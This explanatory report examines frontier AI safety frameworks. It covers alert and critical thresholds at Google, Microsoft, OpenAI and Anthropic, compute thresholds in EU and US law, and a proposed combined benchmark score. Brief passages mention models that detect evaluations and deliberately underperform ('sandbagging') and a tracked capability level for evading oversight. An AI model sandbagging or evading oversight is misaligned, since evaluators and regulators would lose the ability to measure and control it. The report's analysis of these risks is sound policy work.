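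This put the model above the alert threshold, so Google could no longer conclude from the result that the model was far from the critical level. Google had expected its challenges to become too easy and had already commissioned a harder set that simulates complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new challenges from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and released it, keeping its cyber safeguards in place. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also exceeded the alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, according to a model-card excerpt on ConductAtlas.

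The score of zero is good evidence, but it comes from only 13 challenges. A model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would still fail 13 in a row about one time in 18. The company also described the results as preliminary. Its discussion of the cyber tests doesn't include the score that triggers the alert, so a reader can't tell whether 11 out of 12 was far above that score or just over it.

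In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later analysis convinced it that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro then scored below the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than earlier models on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Between the two results, Google DeepMind had changed the threshold by revising its framework to consider expected real-world harm instead of concentrating on capability alone.

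That may well be the better standard, since a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to a terrorist. But anyone who followed only the alerts would have concluded that the danger had fallen. Such changes are easier to foresee under the current policy, because if a model sets off an alert but remains far from the critical level, the company may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious. But it also lets the company raise a threshold that its own model has just crossed, so the company ought to publish the old and new values and the reason for the change.

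### Microsoft's general benchmarks

The tests in Google's alerts resemble the dangerous activity. Microsoft starts further away, with benchmarks of general ability. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff test advanced models on six kinds of skill:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- planning and tool use
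- software engineering

If a model shows "frontier capabilities" on general tests, Microsoft assesses it more deeply for specific dangers. Microsoft calls the general tests a leading indicator, but they can miss a specialised model that is dangerous without being good at much else. Microsoft acknowledges that the approach is provisional and intends to move towards testing for the dangers directly.

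Under the framework, Microsoft includes a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. This figure is not a cut-off for models, and the framework gives no score at which deeper assessment begins. The rule keeps saturated tests out, but if the best models rise from 60% to 85% on a test, Microsoft must replace it, and a later model's results will not be directly comparable with an earlier one's.

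Microsoft uses compute to help decide which models to test. If it fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the original's training compute, it runs the general tests again. For an outside model whose training compute it doesn't know, it sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$.

The deeper assessment rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft defines these levels in words because it thinks the science is too immature for more rigid definitions. The levels for autonomy come closest to a measurement. "Low" includes software tasks that take a person less than an hour, "medium" includes tasks of a few hours, and "high" includes several days of general work. If a model rates high or critical, Microsoft must reduce the risk to medium or low before deployment.

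Most of this dates from the first version in February 2025. A year later, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, and aligned the framework's scope with the new laws in the EU, California and New York. It has not yet written risk levels for either addition.

### What a low score can rule out

Google's alerts and Microsoft's general tests rest on the same reasoning. If a dangerous activity requires a certain skill, a model without that skill cannot do it. A low score on a good test of the skill is therefore evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the activity also requires other abilities, such as laboratory technique or recovering from mistakes. Google DeepMind describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice biology questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

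A low benchmark score can be much stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of new models could seriously help somebody build a weapon, and 98% of those models score high on a biology quiz, as do 60% of the harmless ones. If a model scores low, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If it scores high, the chance rises only to about 15%. Now suppose that models improve until 95% of the harmless ones also score high. A high score then leaves the chance at about 10%, and few models score low. The quiz is now of little use, even though nobody has cheated and the questions are no worse than before.

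Google's test for automated AI research still worked as a rule-out in late 2025. It used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering problems that take people several hours each. Gemini 3 Pro got 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and for most tasks Google used the best result. The model's overall score was still well below the alert threshold. A model that does badly on these tasks is unlikely to speed up AI development much. But the tasks are a small part of what researchers do, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to choose a promising research question.

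When a challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, a failure is more informative the more attempts the model had. A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. Google's cyber tests used between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty.

The argument fails if the skill is not necessary, for example because an attacker already knows how to handle a virus and does not need a model that does. It also fails if testers do not draw out the model's full ability, or if the model detects the test and performs below its ability. OpenAI listed this last problem, which it called "sandbagging", as an area needing more research.

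Anthropic and OpenAI used scores as evidence of whether a model had reached thresholds they had defined in words. In the versions of their policies that METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. No benchmark measures that ability directly, but a model that fails at short research tasks does not have it. For biological risk, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, with trials of how much the model helped novices and tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. A poor LAB-Bench score would have been evidence against the danger, but a good score could not have replaced the trials with people.

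OpenAI described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A company that reaches this conclusion can no longer cite failures on necessary tasks as evidence, so it must either find harder tests or decide about release on other grounds.

### When models pass the rule-out tests

By 2025, Google was combining its biology quizzes with other evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, specialists examined long answers for detail and novelty, and other experts tried to extract help with particular stages of an attack. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory, some with language models and some with only the internet. This evidence was indirect because the trial used an older Gemini model. The experts found that Gemini 3 Pro was accurate and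 could save time, but that its answers lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need. Google therefore relied mainly on expert judgement, and little on the quiz scores, when it decided that the model was below the critical level.

The answer was less clear for Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber-attacks and for biological information. The company reached the same conclusion about a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to evade oversight and to understand the setting it operates in.

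Google applies safeguards when it cannot rule out a capability, even if it has not found that the model has it. For Argon, the "cannot rule out" finding led to a staged release with added safeguards. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that only trusted cyber defenders had access at launch. Argon was available in the Gemini app about two weeks later, when Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* covered the next model.

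The Argon report also contains new "holistic" assessments, including one that looks at how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a newsletter commentary on the report, Zvi writes that the large developers increasingly run many tests and then decide how the results look. He thinks this can work at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only wants to appear safe. He finds the decisions so far reasonable, but complains that no company will commit to anything. He also finds many of the report's scores impossible to interpret.

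His objection is fair, though a fixed score would not have solved Google's problem. Under a cut-off of 11 out of 12 on the old cyber challenges, Gemini 3 Pro would have counted as dangerous even though it could not complete a single realistic attack. Judgement worked better in that case, but when a company relies on it, nobody outside can predict the decision or show afterwards that the company broke its rule, in the way critics could with xAI's MASK limit.

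For automated AI research, companies can also watch their own progress. Google's policy allows this because the company does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. In the version METR compared, OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. Anthropic's highest threshold in the same area was a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling. A company could track its pace of improvement with a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

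Such trend measures capture the concern more directly than a set of engineering puzzles does, but they show a change late. OpenAI calls its measure of pace a "lagging indicator". If progress must be five times faster for several months before the threshold is crossed, the company will have built several generations of models by then. The cause of faster progress can also be unclear, because the company may have bought more chips or hired more people.

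Surveys of staff are quicker. xAI said in its December 2025 framework that it might publish employees' views on future capability gains and the share of its code that its models write. Employees see how a model performs on real work, including tasks that no benchmark covers. But they also have a financial interest in the company, and they may picture different jobs when asked a question such as "could this model replace a junior researcher?" The share of code is more objective but may be a poor measure of speed, since a model can write 90% of the code while people spend their time checking it. Neither measure would make a good threshold by itself.

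### Two companies' thresholds for the same risk

Companies that rely on judgement could still share a standard if their written thresholds meant the same thing. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a "high" level for help with biological weapons, and the two definitions look similar. The table below compares OpenAI's policy as of December 2025 with Microsoft's February 2026 framework.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
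|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | A medium-skilled person, for example with a science or engineering education |
| What they can then do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Amount of help | "Meaningful" | "Meaningful" |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
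| Consequence | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No deployment until mitigations lower the rating to medium or low |

Under Microsoft's definition, a model can also reach "high" by helping an expert with a novel threat. For the less skilled group, the most important difference is the baseline. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 20% could do it with models that anyone can download today, and 24% could do it with a new model. OpenAI would measure the gain from the 2021 tools, which is 19 percentage points, while Microsoft would measure it from today's downloadable models, which is four points and might not seem meaningful to its staff. The same model could therefore be "high" at one company and "medium" at the other, even if both got identical results on identical tests.

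A fixed baseline keeps the standard from slipping as the whole industry advances, while comparison with a current baseline measures what a particular release adds and is therefore a better guide to whether withholding it would prevent harm.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, warned of this kind of disagreement, in which one laboratory pauses a model and another releases a similar one as safe. He proposes that regulators define each risk level by several concrete demonstrations and assign a model to a level if it can do any of them, or anything equally difficult. This would improve on "significant uplift", but some of his examples still depend on phrases such as "a competent undergraduate student", and regulators would have to decide which unlisted tasks are equally difficult.

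In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, reports an emerging consensus on the core thresholds for cyber risk but acknowledges that they are difficult to set and evaluate. The consensus must be recent, because two months earlier METR's comparison showed that OpenAI had a written cyber threshold while Anthropic still listed cyber operations as a capability it needed to investigate further before setting one.

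The companies list the same dangers and have roughly the same idea of who might misuse a model, which helps a regulator decide what to ask about. But nobody can compare two firms' findings, because the firms have not agreed on a baseline, a test or a score.

Companies also adjust their safeguards in response to one another. When Google DeepMind assesses a release's remaining risk, it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable but less well protected, because its own model would then add less danger. Ayobami cites a similar provision in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached or neared a threshold without adequate ones. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer weakens the standard for the rest. Ayobami argues that government should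 decide whether safeguards can be lowered in such cases, rather than competing laboratories.

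## Choosing what to report: training compute, benchmark scores or both

A regulator that relies on training compute could use a benchmark score instead, or use both. The choice affects how early the regulator hears about a model and which models it never hears about.

### Compute thresholds in law

Three American states and a federal draft bill set the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU does.

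| Rule | Compute threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California's | Enacted, then amended in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Same as California's | Discussion draft in the House of Representatives |

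In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that these figures have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration introduced the $10^{26}$ figure in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had reached it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this was deliberate, because the order was aimed at future models whose abilities nobody could yet predict. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remains in state law.

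In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate the total before a large training run begins, because developers allocate chips well in advance. The two weeks may start then. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and describes how the provider reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring its compute, because later training counts towards the same total.

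Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 gave companies more time to meet some duties, but not those on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The Commission has few people to check what providers report, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit that month (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

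The state laws use compute mainly to determine which developers have duties. California counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

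New York's law originally had a second test, a minimum of $100 million in compute costs. The law also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. The cost test could have exempted some very large models, because Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $70 million.

### How a developer estimates compute

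For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

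Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Austria's regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That figure puts the model at almost four times the EU's threshold but well below the American one.

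A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. For example, 16,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieve 40% of it take just under 70 days to perform $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The share achieved is the easiest input to get wrong. If the provider assumes 40% but the chips achieved 50%, its estimate is a fifth too low.

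Deciding which computation to include is harder. The European Commission generally wants providers to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with an AI model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the original training of a model that it later distils.

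That last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose a company uses $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train a large model. It then uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to generate examples with that model and $3 \times 10^{24}$ to train a small model on them. The small model's total is $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, even though the small model may have acquired much of the large model's ability.

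Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and argue that repeating the calculation for every fine-tuned version would be a burden. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The lawmakers' broader count seems safer now, because a developer that used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning could otherwise leave much of its training out of the total.

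The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider with an honest estimate of $8 \times 10^{24}$ may therefore have used as much as $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold. This imprecision matters little for a model at three times the threshold, but it makes the threshold's exact value less meaningful.

### Who can check the figure

Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's rules and the revoked American order both relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical check.

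Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical check on reported training compute today. They show which chips a customer rented and for how long, without revealing the model or its training data. However, they don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a customer can split its work between several cloud companies. Electricity use can show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

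Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly mislead the government about it, because they would have a good chance of being caught. The argument is weaker for small understatements near the threshold, which a regulator could hardly distinguish from honest error.

Experts disagree about whether compute or capability is easier for outsiders to verify. Heim and Koessler favour compute because a cloud company can check it without inspecting the model, while a capability test needs access and expertise that regulators may lack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can repeat an evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines.

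Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply at different times. Before release, a cloud company already has its billing records, while outsiders usually have no access to the model. After release, anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but rerunning the training is too expensive. A repeated test can confirm that the reported score is correct, but not that it reflects the model's full ability.

### How the two quantities compare

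| | Training compute | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| When available | Before training, as an estimate | Once there is a model to test |
| Cost to obtain | Very low | Low for simple benchmarks, high for expert-led tests |
| Outside verification | Possible for rented chips, hard elsewhere | Possible for anyone with access to the model |
| Link to capability | Indirect | Closer, but limited to the skills in the test |
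| Ease of understating | Hard without weakening the model | Easy, for example with poor prompts |
| Effect of more efficient training | More capable models fall below the threshold | Scores rise with ability |
| Effect of distillation | A capable small model can look weak | Scores reflect inherited ability |
| Effect of heavy computation at use | Does not change the figure | Raises the score if the tester allows it |

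Compute is related to risk through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to improve its capabilities, and better capabilities tend to increase the risk. If each link has a correlation of 0.8, in a simple linear model with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. A benchmark score is connected to risk by two links, from score to capability and from capability to risk, so its correlation with risk is $0.8^2$, or 0.64. In this example, the score predicts risk better than compute does, but still far from perfectly.

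Compute is harder to understate than a score, because training on less of it with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. But developers have some ways around a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four that other researchers identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an already trained model, and using much more computation when the model runs. The EU's counting rules don't address this last method, but they partly address the reuse of components, because a provider must include the compute behind any existing weights it builds into its model.

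That omission matters because newer reasoning models can improve their answers by working for longer or trying several approaches. Ansari gives an example in which a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ in a model that can try repeatedly. The second model would fall below both the European and American thresholds. Testers using a benchmark would detect its ability only if they let it work as long as a determined user would, since a two-minute limit could miss what the model can do in ten hours.

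More efficient training causes a similar problem, even if nobody is trying to avoid regulation. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need only $10^{25}$ in a little over three years. A fixed compute threshold would miss models it was meant to catch, while a threshold based on a suitable benchmark would still catch them.

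### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler acknowledge most of these weaknesses but still consider compute the best first filter. They reason that a crude measure should trigger only light and easily reversible duties, while burdensome or lasting restrictions should depend on a more accurate measure.

They also argue that some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, are useful only if they are in place during training. A developer can plan for them if it knows from its compute budget that the model will cross the threshold. A benchmark score would arrive too late, and forecasts of scores are still unreliable.

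Transformer also argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests of every new model, which would be a heavy burden on start-ups. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year and each full evaluation costs $500,000. Testing them all would cost $250 million, while testing only the 20 that used the most compute would cost $10 million.

Cost is a strong reason not to give every model a full evaluation, but a weaker reason not to use benchmarks as the filter. If a regulator required five simple benchmarks at $1,000 each, screening 500 models would cost $2.5 million. Compute's lower cost is therefore not enough to make it the better filter. Its main advantages are that developers know it earlier than benchmark scores and find it harder to manipulate.

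Bommasani and colleagues accept compute as a first filter but conclude that regulators should not use it alone. They want regulators to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to prevent cyber-attacks, for instance, a test of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities may be more suitable. They compare such a test to the American limit on lead in children's products, which depends on a laboratory test of the product. They also want regulators to be able to change a threshold or replace the measure altogether.

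Their report finds thresholds based on evaluation results promising, but says it is still unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough. Competent testers can disagree about how to find out whether a model would help an attacker, because there is no settled method like the one laboratories use to measure lead.

California's legislature only partly followed this advice. SB 53, signed three months later, defines a frontier model by its compute and uses revenue to decide which developers have the strictest duties. The report had advised against general measures of company size because small firms can build influential models, and cited China's DeepSeek as an example. Still, the law's duties mostly concern transparency and reporting, which a crude filter can reasonably trigger.

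### The case for capability-based definitions

A fixed compute threshold will also cover more models over time. The research group Epoch AI has counted the models above each threshold and projected future numbers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and 2030. The 2027 figure comes from Maldonado.

| Threshold | Models above it by mid-2025 | Projected by 2027 | Projected by 2030 |
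|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | At least 30 | No figure cited | 357 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | A handful | About 30 | 239 |

On these projections, the number of models above the American threshold would double roughly every year between 2027 and 2030. By 2030, about two-thirds of the models above the EU's threshold would also be above the American one, so the tenfold difference between the thresholds would matter much less than it did in 2025. There would be about ten models above the EU's threshold for each of the 36 people in its evaluation unit today, although some of those models might not be on sale in Europe.

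Maldonado concludes that rules meant for a few exceptional models will burden many ordinary ones while missing efficient models that are just as capable as those they cover. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body at NIST, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sexton considers compute workable for now but also prefers a definition that can change, ideally one based on capability. He would give the federal government the power to write it because companies release their models across state lines.

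The growing count means the threshold is too low only if most of the models above it are harmless, and that can't be determined from training compute. If 239 models could help someone cause mass casualties, a law that covered only the best ten would be inadequate.

Maldonado's proposal calls for a definition that covers models with dangerous capabilities and stays focused on a small number at the frontier. These aims are compatible only while few models are dangerous. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help an attacker disable a power station. If a hundred better models exist by 2028, it will no longer be at the frontier, but it will be just as useful to the attacker unless the power station has improved its defences. A definition based on a fixed capability would still cover the model, while one based on its rank would not.

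### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June 2026

Two of the largest developers have published proposals that handle this choice differently. Anthropic (2026) proposes regulating developers that develop models requiring more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually.

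Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, but its money test would exclude a university or small start-up that crossed it. The spending condition would also cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but has no product to sell, which California's strictest rules would miss because it falls outside the state's "large" category. A small, efficient company with a dangerous model could still fall outside both sets of rules. Anthropic recognises that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and says it may then make sense to add a capability threshold.

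OpenAI's blueprint relies on capability from the start. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, and developers above "specified capability thresholds" to undergo regular outside assessments, but it doesn't specify the thresholds. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the necessary measurements do not yet exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), and even the methods for cyber and biological risks are unsettled.

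OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with developers and other experts. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement will also define what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape the rule without writing the law. Maldonado's plan has the same weakness, since she also wants CAISI to consult the private sector. Khan accepts that the agency needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision itself.

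Her objection is strongest for loss of control and self-improvement. It is weaker for cyber capability, since federal agencies reportedly already have a classified benchmark for it. Congress could therefore introduce capability thresholds one risk at a time. Until a usable test exists for a given risk, the regulator can at least use a compute threshold to identify which models to ask about.

The order of these steps matters because OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan points out that if Congress removed the states' compute thresholds before CAISI had working capability tests, there could be a period with neither. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

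### Compute selects, evaluation decides

The most practical arrangement for now is a two-stage system in which a compute threshold identifies the models that deserve attention and evaluations then determine what restrictions they need. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

Heim and Koessler would have the compute threshold immediately trigger a few precautions, such as stronger security, which the developer could drop if evaluations later showed they were unnecessary. The EU's procedure for contesting systemic-risk status is similar in that the provider's extra duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission considers the provider's evidence and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not grant exemptions on the basis of safeguards,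 because it regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

The weakness of using a compute threshold to choose which models to evaluate is that it can miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 300 models, ten of which are dangerous, and the threshold selects 40, including eight of the ten. If evaluations detect 90% of the dangerous models tested, the system will find about seven. Even perfect evaluations would find only eight, because the other two would never be tested.

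A rule can use a benchmark score to cover models that fall below its compute threshold. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models above a compute threshold as well as models with similar capabilities. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Either measure should be enough on its own. If a rule required both high compute and a high score, a developer could avoid it by lowering whichever was easier to lower, which would usually be the score.

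Suppose that, in the example, a set of cheap benchmarks selects another 30 models, including one of the two dangerous models that the compute threshold missed. The evaluators would then examine nine of the ten dangerous models and recognise about eight. They would do 70 evaluations instead of 40 to find roughly one more dangerous model.

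## Choosing benchmarks and combining them into one score

A regulator that wants to use benchmark scores to cover models that a compute threshold misses has to decide which benchmarks count and how to combine their results into one number. Hobbhahn and colleagues addressed both decisions in a study for the Joint Research Centre, using 33 models and data from February 2025. They describe the result as a proof of concept with many known failures, so the method deserves more weight than any single score.

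### Which benchmarks qualify

Under the proposal, a benchmark should be generally accepted, public, and not saturated. It should also measure general capabilities and require no more than $1,000 and three days of work. If a good benchmark is too expensive, the regulator can specify a subset of its tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents, the study suggests using 50 of the 500 tasks.

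One sign of acceptance is more than 100 citations by other researchers. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that such indicators are arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick. Citations take years to build up, so older tests have an advantage. HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming problems, had 5,561 citations in July 2025, more than ten times as many as MMLU-Pro. Yet Hobbhahn and colleagues consider it plausible that leading models had already saturated HumanEval.

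The saturation criterion is lenient because a benchmark counts as saturated only when the three best models are all within one percentage point of the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, an undated page from the research group's model database, gives the best score on GPQA-diamond as 97%. The benchmark would therefore not count as saturated, although three points leave little room to tell the leading models apart. The regulator could lower the ceiling if the answer key is wrong on some questions, and it probably should when scores are this close to full marks.

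Requiring benchmark questions to be public lets providers test their own models, but the questions may end up in training data. The study also recommends making the benchmarks as diverse as possible, since five mathematics tests would mostly measure the same skill.

Its suggested set has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 (the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems), HumanEval, and subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench. The last two test agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools. The worked example uses only the first four, so its formula includes no agent test, although Hobbhahn and colleagues want at least one and preferably several. That is a serious gap for models that people use mainly as agents.

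### From four results to one number

The study combines the results by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. With two benchmarks, each model is a dot on a graph. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line along the cloud's length, and a model's position on that line is its combined score. The calculation works the same way with four benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this score as a measure of general capability.

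The regulator keeps a table of models and their results, and calculates three quantities for each benchmark $i$. The mean $m_i$ is the average result, the scale $s_i$ measures how widely results vary, and the loading $c_i$ is the benchmark's share in the first component. For a model with results $x_i$,

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i c_i \, \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the scale puts all the benchmarks on an equal footing, even if one uses percentages and another a scale of its own. Once the regulator has fixed $m_i$, $s_i$ and $c_i$, the expression reduces to four weights and a constant:

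$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30\,\text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

Each result goes in as a fraction between 0 and 1. The constant places the average of the 33 models at zero.

The analysis treats the four tests almost equally. Their shares of the loadings are 26.4% for MMLU-Pro, 25.1% each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 23.3% for HumanEval. The weights differ, making GPQA-diamond seem most important, because scores vary more on some tests than on others. The published figures imply standard deviations of about 15 points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval, so one point on GPQA-diamond represents a larger difference between models than one point on HumanEval.

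Anyone with the four results can calculate the combined score. The table below shows the calculation for GPT-4o, the study's reference model, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| | Weight | GPT-4o result | Weighted | Llama 3.1 405B result | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
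| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 | | 0.51 |

With unrounded weights, the study's scores are 0.993 and 0.523. These differ only slightly from the scores with rounded weights, but the difference could affect whether a model meets a cut-off. If a regulator set the cut-off at GPT-4o's unrounded score of 0.993 but published only the rounded formula, GPT-4o would fall below the cut-off under that formula. The regulator would therefore need to publish the unrounded weights.

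Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that weights the benchmarks equally or by the authority's judgement. A plain average gives GPT-4o 63.8% and Llama 59.3%, and it puts the same eight models above GPT-4o as the full method does. A regulator would probably do better with the plain average, because a company's lawyers or a judge could check it without learning any statistics.

### The tiered screen

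To spare weak models the full set of tests, the study proposes three steps, with percentages that it calls illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% does not count as having high-impact capabilities.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the combined score.

The screen works well on the study's own table, removing no model that the formula would have caught. It removes 19 of the 33 models at the first step and three more at the second. Of the remaining 11, nine score at least as high as GPT-4o (counting GPT-4o itself), while Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro score lower.

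The screen could exclude a model with a high combined score if its benchmark results were uneven. A model that scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on both MATH-level-5 and HumanEval would have a combined score of about 2.17, more than twice GPT-4o's and high enough for fourth place in the table. But it would fall one point short on GPQA-diamond, which would end the process at the second step. A developer could also avoid the duties by deliberately failing a single inexpensive test.

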